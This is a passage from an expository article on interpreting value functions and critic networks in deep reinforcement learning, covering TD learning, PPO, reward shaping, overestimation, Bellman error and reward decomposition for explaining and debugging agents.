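# Interpreting value functions and critic networks in deep reinforcement learning

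## What a value function is and how a critic learns one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical signal, the reward. At each step, the agent's environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and moves to a new state. In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a move. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every move before the end. The agent acts according to its policy, written π, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes either the policy or predictions that determine it.

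Many of these agents also contain a critic, a network or network output that estimates, for each state, the reward the agent will collect from there on. This estimate is a natural place to start when trying to understand an agent, but it is easy to misread because many different causes can produce the same value. Its meaning depends on a few definitions and on how the critic was trained.

### Return, value and advantage

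The return is the sum of future rewards from some step t on, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.81 to the return. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The discount therefore sets both the scale of a critic's output and how far ahead it forecasts. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) point out in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that a discount below 1 amounts to dropping effects that arrive much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps. They treat γ as a setting of the algorithm. The designer wants total undiscounted reward, and the discount deliberately distorts that goal to make learning less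 noisy. Even an accurate critic can therefore forecast something different from what the designer cares about.

The value function V(s) is the expected return when the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better action a is than what the policy does on average in state s.

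In a small example, five squares, A to E, lie in a row. A piece starts in the middle and moves left or right with equal probability. Leaving the row on the right gives a reward of 1, leaving on the left gives 0, and there is no discount (γ = 1). The value of each square is then the chance of leaving on the right: 1/6 for A, 2/6 for B, 3/6 for C, 4/6 for D and 5/6 for E. At C, a step to the right leads to D, so its action value is 4/6 and its advantage is +1/6. A step to the left has an advantage of −1/6. If the policy changes to "always move right", every square has a value of 1, although the board and the rewards are the same. A value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state, which is easy to forget when a figure shows only a picture of a game and a number.

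The values of neighbouring states constrain one another, and the Bellman equation expresses the constraint:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′,r|s,a) [r + γV(s′)]

In words, the value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Both expectations average over the actions the policy might take and the environment's possible responses, whose probabilities are p. For square C, the equation gives ½ × 2/6 + ½ × 4/6 = 3/6, which is the correct value. With a discount below 1, the true value function is the only function that satisfies the equation in every state.

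### What the critic trains toward

Beyond toy problems, there are too many states to list, and the probabilities p are usually unknown, so a network learns to approximate V from experience. Training is a form of regression. For each state the agent visited, the algorithm computes a target and adjusts the network's weights to bring its output closer to that target. The methods differ in how they compute the target.

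The most direct target is a measured return. In this approach, called Monte Carlo, the agent plays to the end of the episode (one game, or one attempt at a task), and the algorithm adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state. These targets are correct on average but noisy, because every chance event and random action between the state and the end of the episode affects the sum. Learning also has to wait until the episode is over.

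Sutton (1988) gave the first formal treatment of an alternative, temporal-difference (TD) learning, which learns from the difference between successive predictions instead of the difference between a prediction and the final outcome. The target is the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The gap between this target and the present estimate is the TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

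Suppose the critic estimates the current state's value at 0.5. The agent acts, receives no reward, and reaches a state with an estimated value of 0.8. With a discount of 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22. With a step size of 0.1, a critic that stores its values in a table would raise its estimate for the first state from 0.5 to 0.522. The estimate rises without a reward because the discounted estimate for the new state, 0.72, is higher than 0.5. In a neural network, the same update changes weights used for many states, so the estimates for similar-looking states shift too.

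Training an estimate on a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn at every step, with much less noise, but it also spreads errors from one estimate to another. If the true value of the second state were 0.3 instead of the estimated 0.8, the target should have been 0.27 and the first state's estimate should have gone down. The algorithm can't detect this error until later experience corrects the second estimate.

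A critic can learn different values from the same data depending on its training target. Suppose there are eight recorded episodes with no discount. In one, the agent starts in state A, receives 0, moves to state B, receives 0, and the episode ends. The other seven start in B and end after one step, six with a reward of 1 and one with 0. Both Monte Carlo and TD learning give B a value of 6/8. Monte Carlo gives A a value of 0, because the only visit to A led to a return of 0. TD learning, repeated over these data until the values converge, gives A a value of 6/8, because A led to B with no reward and B is worth 6/8. Both methods are working as intended, but the TD value is probably the better forecast if the future depends only on the present state.

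Most current agents use a blend. Generalized advantage estimation, which Schulman and colleagues analysed in their 2015 paper, starts from a family of advantage estimates that count one, two, three or more real rewards before falling back on the critic. It then averages the whole family, with weights that shrink by a factor λ (from 0 to 1) for each extra step. The average simplifies to a discounted sum of TD errors:

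Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the agent's next action in the example brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The second TD error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because no reward can follow the end of the episode. With λ = 0, the advantage estimate is just the first error, 0.22. With λ = 1, it is 0.22 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.40, which equals the measured return of 0.9 minus the critic's estimate of 0.5. With λ = 0.95, a common setting, it is 0.391.

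Schulman and colleagues show that λ = 1 gives an estimate that is unbiased even if the critic is inaccurate, but has high variance. λ = 0 gives much lower variance, but the estimate is biased unless the critic is correct. They consider bias the worse problem, because noise averages out with more data, while a biased method can settle on a poor policy no matter how much data it has.

The same calculation also produces the critic's training target. *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the usual method, which adds the advantage estimate to the critic's existing estimate. In the example, the target is 0.72, 0.891 or 0.90, depending on λ. Unless λ = 1, the critic is partly fitting its own earlier output, so its estimates can reflect its training history as well as the environment.

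### Agents that act on values and agents that only train on them

One common design has no separate actor. The network takes in an observation, such as a few frames of a video game, and outputs an action value for each available action. The agent takes the action with the highest value, apart from some random moves for exploration. The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind researchers trained to play Atari games in a 2015 paper, works this way. The value estimates serve as the policy, so changing which action ranks highest changes the agent's behaviour. The design suits problems with a short list of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller, but is awkward for a robot arm that can apply any amount of force.

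An actor-critic agent has an actor, which outputs the policy, and a critic, which estimates values that help to train the actor. Training makes the actions the agent took more or less probable in proportion to some score. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the options for this score: the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, uses the return itself, a refinement subtracts the critic's estimate from the return, and actor-critic methods use an estimate of the advantage. For example, if every action in some state leads to a return between 100 and 102, using raw returns would increase the probability of whatever the agent did, good or bad. Subtracting a value of 101 leaves scores between −1 and 1, which separate the better actions from the worse. The subtraction reduces the noise in the updates without changing their average direction.

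The most familiar algorithm of this type is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. It alternates between two phases. Several copies of the agent first run the current policy for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm computes an advantage estimate for each step. It then makes several passes over these data, updating the networks. The danger in reusing data is that the policy moves too far from the one that generated them. PPO limits this by tracking ρ, the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and maximizing

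min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â )

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the ends of the range and ε is a small number such as 0.2. If an action turned out well (Â > 0), raising its probability helps the objective until the probability is 20% higher than before, and any further increase earns nothing. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

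Meanwhile the critic minimizes the squared difference between its output and its target. Whether this affects the actor's features depends on the wiring. In the shared design, one stack of layers, the trunk, processes the observation, and two small heads read from it: a policy head that outputs action probabilities and a value head that outputs one number. The algorithm then has to optimize both jobs at once:

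L = L_policy − c₁(V(s) − target)² + c₂S

L_policy is the clipped objective above, S measures how random the policy is (a bonus that encourages exploration), and c₁ and c₂ balance the terms. In the separate design, the actor and critic networks share no weights, so c₁ no longer matters. Schulman and colleagues used separate networks for their robotics tasks.

Agents that learn from images often use one trunk for both the policy and the value function. According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, features learned for one task can then help with the other, but the two sets of gradients may differ in size and direction. Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that if the value loss dominates, the trunk can end up good at predicting returns and poor at improving the policy. Sharing also matters for interpretation, because a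 feature in a shared trunk may have been learned for the policy, the value estimate or both, while a feature in a separate critic was learned because it helped to predict value. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) found in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that separate actors and critics learn to rely on different information.

In either design, the critic is usually needed only during training. The actor's probabilities alone determine what the agent does, so deleting the value head would not change its actions. Robotics researchers use this to give the critic information that the actor will never have. *Look Forward to Walk Backward* (2026) trains a robot to walk backward with forward-facing vision. Its actor uses quantities that the robot has to estimate, while its critic receives the exact values during training. Ebi, Ernst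 and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, prove that a critic can use any extra signal that depends on the environment's state without biasing the actor's updates. They also find that a well-chosen signal can match or beat giving the critic the full state.

An actor-critic agent's critic shows what the actor was trained on, which may differ from what the actor uses. A value estimate that drops when an obstacle appears is good evidence that the obstacle affected the training signal, but weaker evidence that the actor responds to it. In a robot like the one above, the actor may have no direct access to information about the obstacle. Some programs do use value estimates to choose actions, such as game-playing programs that consult one while searching through possible moves. Even when an agent doesn't use its critic this way, the critic is worth examining because its errors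 pass into the policy. Bista notes that a critic with systematic errors can be worse than none, since the actor then learns the wrong behaviour efficiently.

### Tools for examining a network

Researchers use four main tools to study the inside of a critic, all of which work on its inputs or its activations, the numbers its hidden layers compute. A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity, such as the distance to an enemy, from the network's activations. An attribution divides one output number among the inputs or hidden units according to their influence on it. An intervention changes some activations while the network runs and measures how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a meaning a person can recognize. A successful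 probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and finding out whether the network uses it usually takes an intervention.

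## What a single value estimate mixes together

The Bellman equation links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it. When the number of states is finite, one can solve all of these equations at once, and the solution shows exactly what goes into a value. Put the states in a fixed order. Let V be the column of their values and r the column of expected immediate rewards. Let P be the state-transition matrix, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that an agent following its policy moves from s to s′ in one step. The Bellman equation becomes V = r + γPV, and rearranging it gives

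V = (I − γP)⁻¹ r = r + γPr + γ²P²r + …

where I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Avrachenkov, Gregoris and Litvak (2026), in *Linking PageRank, Time Reversal, and Policy Evaluation*, point out that the series on the right makes the meaning of V explicit. Pr is the expected reward one step ahead, P²r is the expected reward two steps ahead, and so on, and V adds them up with the discount applied.

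The matrix I − γP has an inverse whenever γ is below 1. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. For any vector x, each entry of Px is a weighted average of the entries of x, so no entry of γPx can be larger in absolute value than γ times the largest absolute value in x. If x is not all zeros, x − γPx therefore cannot be all zeros either, and a square matrix that turns only the zero vector into zero has an inverse.

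Reward enters the formula through r, the discount through γ, and the environment's dynamics through P. The policy affects both r and P, because each is an average over the actions the policy might take, but it has no separate symbol.

Each row of the matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ gives the expected discounted number of visits to every state from a given starting state. If the agent passes through three states in a row and the episode then ends, the row for the first state is (1, 0.9, 0.81) at γ = 0.9. If only the third state gives a reward, so that r = (0, 0, 1), the first state's value is this row times r, or 0.81. An ordinary critic outputs only that product, not the visit counts or rewards separately. Successor features, covered in their own section below, build on the visit counts.

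### Five states with the same value

Many other situations could have produced the 0.81 above. In the table, the episode ends after the last event listed, and the final column gives each state's true value with a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9.

| State | What happens | Arithmetic at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A certain reward of 1 on the third step | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 | 0.980 |
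| B | A certain reward of 0.81 now | 0.81 | 0.810 |
| C | An 81% chance of a reward of 1 now | 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0 = 0.81 | 0.810 |
| D | A reward of 0.9 now and a penalty of 0.1 on the next step | 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.81 | 0.801 |
| E | The policy picks the right action 90% of the time and then receives 1 on the following step; otherwise it receives nothing | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81 | 0.891 |

Someone trying to understand the agent would want to know which of these situations it faces. In A the reward is delayed, in C it is uncertain, and in D there is a penalty on the way. In E the agent's own mistakes lower the value. A policy that always took the right action would raise E to 0.9 and leave the other four values unchanged.

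Even a perfect critic outputs 0.81 for all five states, so the output alone cannot tell them apart. Training doesn't force the hidden layers to distinguish them either, because the loss depends only on the output and its target, and identical activations for all five states would not increase it here. In practice the activations may well differ, which is why it helps to examine activations and inputs as well as the output. Changing what the critic predicts can also help. For example, predicting a separate value for each reward component would expose the penalty in D, and predicting the return distribution would separate B from C.

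Watching a critic over several steps also helps distinguish states that have the same value. On the way from A, an accurate critic outputs 0.81, then 0.9, then 1. From E, it outputs 0.81 and then either 1 or 0, depending on the action. Chance can still mislead an observer who sees only one episode. In state C, the TD error is +0.19 if the reward arrives and −0.81 if it doesn't, even though the critic's estimate was exactly right.

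Given the values of all states, one can recover the reward function or the dynamics, but only if the other ingredients are known. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that for a fixed policy, known dynamics and a known discount, each value function corresponds to exactly one reward function that depends only on the state, given by r = (I − γP)V. For the three-state chain starting at A, this gives 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, then 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, then 1, which are the correct rewards. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (2025) instead recovers the dynamics from the values, assuming a known reward function, a known discount and a deterministic environment. An interpreter can usually look up the discount in the training code, but the dynamics of a complicated environment are often unknown.

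### Values that change while the goal stays the same

Designers often add extra rewards during training to guide an agent toward a distant goal. This is called reward shaping, and it can teach the agent the wrong behavior. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture notes, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's toy version has a penalty of 1 per step, a reward of 100 at the goal and a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward followed by a step back gives a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, so with no discount the agent gets the most reward by never reaching the goal.

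Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this problem. The designer chooses any function Φ(s), called the potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′ the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole episode the discounted bonuses are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. Each positive term cancels the negative term that follows it, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ gets this same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the cyclist example, if the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step back takes away the 3 the agent gained, and the agent loses 2 on a round trip.

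The values do change, to V(s) − Φ(s) for states and Q(s,a) − Φ(s) for actions, under any policy. In state E, the right action has a value of 0.9 and the wrong one has 0. If the designer sets Φ(E) = 0.5 and a potential of 0 everywhere else, the action values become 0.4 and −0.5, and the state's value falls from 0.81 to 0.31. The gap between the actions is still 0.9, and the advantages are unchanged. A designer could give the five tied states any five values in this way. Klassen notes the extreme case, in which the potential equals the optimal value function and every optimal value becomes zero. A critic for that agent would output 0 in every state, even though the agent pursued its goal perfectly well.

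*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states that when episodes have finite length, the potential must be zero in the final states. If Φ = −1 everywhere and γ = 0.9, each step earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. The discounted total is 1 for an episode that never ends but only 0.1 for one that ends after a single step, so the bonus favours longer episodes. Setting the final potential to 0 raises the last bonus to 1, which makes the discounted total 1 for an episode of any length.

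Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse, that apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, potential-based bonuses are the only ones of this type that are safe in every environment. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular environment. The theorem is about exact values, however. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a related result, which treats shaping as a change in the learner's initial values, may not carry over to neural networks. Two agents with the same optimal policy in theory may therefore learn different things in practice.

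Values therefore do not identify a goal. A low or negative output can mean that the agent is in trouble, or only that the designer gave the state a high shaping potential. Observing the agent's behaviour doesn't remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that, for policies trained with a bonus for randomness, an observed optimal policy is compatible with any value function, given a suitable reward. Advantages are safer to compare across differently shaped versions of a task because the potential cancels out.

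### Estimates that are too high

The values so far have been exact, but a trained critic outputs estimates, and some training methods push these in a predictable direction. DQN and its relatives train toward the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, using the network's own estimate of that value. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0.81, and the network's estimate for each is independently off by +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The higher estimate is 0.91 in three cases out of four and 0.71 in the fourth, which averages to 0.86, so the maximum is biased upward even though each estimate is unbiased. For m equally good actions with independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average excess is (m − 1)/(m + 1), which grows from 0.33 with two actions to 0.89 with eighteen. Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states.

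In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) measured overestimation in DQN by comparing the network's estimates with the discounted returns that trained agents actually received. The estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates climbed to extreme levels, and the agents' scores fell as this happened. Overestimation does damage when the excess differs between states or actions. If every value were too high by the same amount, the best action would still have the highest value, and DQN plays Pong optimally despite slightly inflated values.

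To reduce overestimation, Double DQN uses the current network to choose the best next action and an older copy of it, which DQN already keeps for computing targets, to estimate that action's value. If the current network overestimates an action by chance, the older copy may estimate its value more accurately. The median score across the 49 Atari games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

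Double DQN reduced overestimation but did not remove it. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that it still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, all but Montezuma's Revenge. Double DQN evaluates the network's chosen actions with an older copy of the same network, which tends to share its errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado instead trained two sets of action values on different samples of experience, using each set to evaluate the actions chosen by the other. This lowered overestimation in 42 games and improved play in 47, so better play did not always come with less overestimation. When the two sets had entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low, and the agents played somewhat worse than when the sets shared hidden layers.

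The direction of the error depends on details of the training algorithm that the output doesn't show. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists other remedies, such as averaging past networks or training toward the lower of two critics' estimates, which is deliberately cautious. A PPO critic avoids this source of bias because its target has no maximum, but it can still be wrong for other reasons.

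### Estimates that are consistent but wrong

Recorded experience is enough to judge how well a critic satisfies the Bellman equation. The Bellman error of an estimate is the gap between the two sides of the equation, or equivalently the probability-weighted average of the TD error over everything that could happen next. In state C, the errors of +0.19 and −0.81 average out to 0, as they should for a correct estimate. If the Bellman error is 0 in every state, every value is exactly right, but a small Bellman error does not guarantee that the values are nearly right.

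*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate value estimates. The value error is the estimate minus the true value. Up to sign, the Bellman error equals the value error in the current state minus γ times the expected value error in the next state, so errors in the same direction largely cancel. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1. A critic whose estimates are off by +1 or −1 at random also has an average absolute Bellman error of about 1, although its value errors are a hundred times smaller. At this discount, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average absolute value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

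When data are missing, a critic can satisfy the Bellman equation on every recorded transition and still be wrong. Suppose every reward is 0, so all true values are 0, and the data contain only one transition, from one state to another. If γ = 0.9 and the critic outputs 9 for the first state and 10 for the second, the equation holds exactly, because 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10, but both estimates are wrong. The equation would also hold if the estimates were 900 and 1,000.

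In standard benchmarks too, a critic with a much lower Bellman error can have a much larger value error. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics to evaluate a fixed expert policy on five simulated robotics tasks, and measured the true values by running the policy. They compared Bellman residual minimization, which adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to make them agree, with fitted Q-evaluation, which holds the target fixed while it updates the current estimate, much as DQN does. On a simulated humanoid task, using data from a slightly randomized version of the expert, the residual method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53 and a value error of 69% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error of 138 and a value error of 3%.

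The Bellman error is informative in one case. It correlated strongly with the value error when the data came from the expert policy itself and the researchers compared only critics trained with the same method. A falling loss within one such run is therefore mild evidence of improvement, but it is poor evidence when comparing different methods or when the data come from a different policy. The reliable way to check a particular estimate is to compare it with a Monte Carlo value, calculated by running the policy many times from that state and averaging the returns. This requires a simulator or a way to reset the environment, which not every application has.

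### Two temporal-difference errors

The TD error is ambiguous in a deep network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) distinguishes two quantities that researchers have treated as the same. The explicit TD error is the usual one, the target minus the current estimate of a state's value. The implicit TD error is the change in that estimate after the update, divided by the step size.

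When the estimates are stored in a table, the implicit and explicit errors are equal. In the example from the previous section, an explicit error of 0.22 and a step size of 0.1 raised an estimate from 0.5 to 0.522, so the implicit error is 0.022/0.1 = 0.22. Suppose instead that the critic computes its estimate as a weighted sum of features, and the features for this state are 1 and 2. The update changes both weights in proportion to their features, and the implicit error becomes the explicit error times 1² + 2² = 5. The estimate rises to 0.61, five times the increase in the table. In training on a batch of states, the update for one state also moves the estimates for the others, and with a nonlinear network there is no simple formula for the implicit error.

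Rojas and Lee measured the gap in two tasks. In balancing an inverted pendulum, it was larger for a small neural network than for a linear critic. In the Atari game Breakout, it was larger for a network with 6.7 million weights than for one with 0.4 million. It shrank in both tasks as learning stabilized. The experiments don't isolate the cause very well, because the two Breakout networks had the same number of layers and differed mainly in size, and the pendulum comparison also changed how the critic processed batches. Rojas and Lee leave open how large the gap can get in deep networks, and they list the choice of optimizer as one possible source of it.

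The difference between the explicit and implicit TD error affects algorithms that use the error for something besides training the critic. Some agents maximize average reward per step and use the TD error to keep a running estimate of that average. In Breakout, the explicit error could make this estimate diverge, and switching to the implicit error made it more stable. For an actor-critic agent on a simulated running task, using the implicit error as the advantage estimate gave only slightly better results. In training logs, a TD error of 0.22 measures how far the estimate was from its target, not how much the critic learned from that step. The two can differ most early in training, when the errors are largest.

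## Splitting a value by source of reward and by time

A single output of 0.81 hides both the penalty in state D and the delay in state A. A critic can keep such details visible by outputting the parts of its estimate separately. Designers often build a reward from several terms, such as a bonus for landing a spacecraft and penalties for crashing it and for burning fuel, and the critic can have one output for each term. It can also have one output for each future step. In both cases the parts add up to the ordinary value if they all describe the same policy.

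### When components add up

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of m reward components:

R(s,a) = w₁R₁(s,a) + … + wₘRₘ(s,a)

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the discount applies to every component equally. So for any policy π,

Q^π(s,a) = w₁Q₁^π(s,a) + … + wₘQₘ^π(s,a)

where Qᵢ^π is the expected discounted sum of component i alone when the agent takes action a and then follows π. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove this and note that the sum is less restrictive than it looks, because each component can be any function of the state and action. The weights stay outside the component values, so one can also work out what the same policy would be worth under different weights without retraining the critic.

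Every term in the equation has the same policy π. Suppose an agent is one step from a fork with a gold coin on the left and a silver coin on the right, each worth 1, and it can take only one. Gold and silver are separate reward components, and there is no discount, so the true value is 1. If each head learns the value of always going for its own coin, both output 1, and the sum is 2, which no policy can achieve. If both heads evaluate a policy that turns left, the gold head outputs 1 and the silver head outputs 0, which gives the correct sum. The error can also lead the agent to a worse choice. If it could collect a certain 1.5 instead of walking to the fork, it would compare 1.5 with 2, walk to the fork, and end up with 1.

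The difference comes down to one detail of the training target. A head can bootstrap from its own best next action,

rᵢ + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′,a′)

or from the action a⁺ that has the highest total over all heads,

rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(s′,a⁺)

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a system in which several subagents learn action values for their own reward functions, and a central arbitrator picks the action with the highest total value. The system reaches a globally optimal policy if each subagent learns with Sarsa, whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next. If each subagent's target instead uses the next action that is best for its own reward, the system's behaviour is suboptimal.

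van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, brought decomposition to deep networks in order to speed up learning. A single component often depends on only a few features of the state, which makes its value function easier to learn than the full one. Their architecture, HRA, scored above human level in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), each HRA head bootstraps from its own best action. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead describes "mean bootstrapping", which averages over the next actions. Heads of that type do share a policy, since they all evaluate an agent that moves at random, and at the fork each would output 0.5. Their sum is consistent, but it is the value of acting at random.

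In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) wanted to use the components as explanations rather than to speed up learning, so each one had to be correct. They proved that, when the values are stored in a table, the target with the shared action a⁺ converges to the optimal policy and the correct component values. They then compared it with the version of HRA in which each head uses its own best action, using a small grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure where they could calculate the exact component values. The shared target found the optimal policy, with component errors close to zero.

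HRA failed in a way that closely resembles the fork. In the cell directly below a treasure, the agent could have moved up to collect it and end the episode, but it moved right into a wall and stayed there. For moving right, the gold head counted gold the agent could still fetch, and the treasure head also counted the treasure. Moving up had a lower total because it was the only move that prevented the agent from collecting the gold. HRA also failed on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where its agent learned to crash. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute this to each head minimizing its own penalty, such as for fuel or speed, independently of the others.

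### Explaining a choice between two actions

Reliable components can show why an agent prefers action a₁ to action a₂. Juozapaitis and colleagues define the reward difference explanation as the list of differences Δᵢ = Qᵢ(s,a₁) − Qᵢ(s,a₂), one for each component. Positive entries favour a₁, negative entries favour a₂, and the entries sum to the difference between the two action values.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent's choice in the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots from a burrowing gopher. Hitting the gopher earns a reward of 0.8 and filling a hole earns 0.15. The agent moved left when it could have moved left and swung its shovel at the same time.

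| Action | Gopher component | Ground component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Left and swing | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

Swinging immediately is slightly better for filling holes, but moving left is much better for hitting the gopher, so moving left is better overall. Lu and colleagues suggest that the agent was moving into position to earn both rewards with a later swing. The numbers are compatible with such a plan, but equally compatible with anything else that made a hit more likely or brought it sooner. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions rest on their subjective assessment.

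With ten or more components, a full list of differences is hard to read. The minimal sufficient explanation shortens it in two steps:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. The critical advantages are the smallest set of positive differences whose sum exceeds that total.
2. Add up the critical advantages, leaving out the smallest. The critical disadvantages are the smallest set of negative differences whose combined size exceeds this sum. They show why every critical advantage is necessary.

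If the differences are +6, +4, +1, −5, −2 and −0.5, the negative ones add up to −7.5. Both +6 and +4 are needed to outweigh that total, so they are the critical advantages. Without the +4, the critical advantages add up to 6, which −5 and −2 together outweigh, so those two are the critical disadvantages. The explanation leaves out +1 and −0.5. In the Gopher case, it leaves out nothing. If every difference is positive, both sets are empty, and a₁ is better than a₂ on every component.

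### Debugging with components

MacGlashan and colleagues adapted decomposition to actor-critic agents, starting from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Their version, SAC-D, gives the critic one output per reward component, including one for the bonus, and sums the outputs before updating the actor.

The simplest implementation did significantly worse than SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to counter overestimation, and one cause of the poor results was doing this separately for each component. If two components have estimates of 3 and 1 in one critic and 1 and 3 in the other, both critics total 4, but taking the lower estimate for each component gives a total of 2. SAC-D therefore takes every component from whichever critic has the lower total. Adding a method for reconciling conflicting gradients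 brought SAC-D slightly above SAC in aggregate over eight simulated tasks, though its scores varied more.

A component with a large value may have no effect on the agent's choices, for example if it is a reward of 50 that the agent will get whatever it does. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by how much removing it changes the gradient used to improve the action. The other components cancel out, so the influence is proportional to the component's weight times how steeply its value estimate changes around the chosen action.

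Comparing components with the returns the agent actually received exposed several faults:

- In Lunar Lander, the prediction for the landing bonus went flat near the end of the episode, while the actual return did not. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before paying the bonus, and the observations do not change during the wait, so the critic had no way to tell how close the reward was. Adding a feature for the time since the lander stopped moving improved the predictions.
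- The crash component is never positive, but its estimate kept drifting above zero after the agent learned to land. Forcing the right sign fixed the estimate without affecting the policy's performance.
- A two-legged robot on an obstacle course tended to stand still early in training. At that stage, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward. Raising the weight of the penalty gradually from 0.01 to 1 sped up learning.

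Juozapaitis and colleagues found a similar sign error in their HRA agent for Lunar Lander, where components that only give penalties had huge positive estimates. They traced it to the optimizer, which could produce small positive values early in training that bootstrapping then amplified. This error would be hard to notice from the total alone.

Both groups also found that shaping rewards strongly affected Lunar Lander agents. Near the landing pad, where Juozapaitis and colleagues expected the crash penalty to matter most, the shaping terms for speed and distance dominated the agent's choice of action. In reward-shaping theory, the exact component value of a potential-based bonus is −Φ(s) whatever the agent does, provided that the potential is zero in final states, so it is the same for every action. A large difference between actions in a shaping component therefore means either that the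 bonus doesn't have this form or that the estimates are wrong.

Robotics researchers still use this design. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) gives PPO one value branch per reward component and uses a language model to help adjust the components' weights during training.

### Whether the explanations help people

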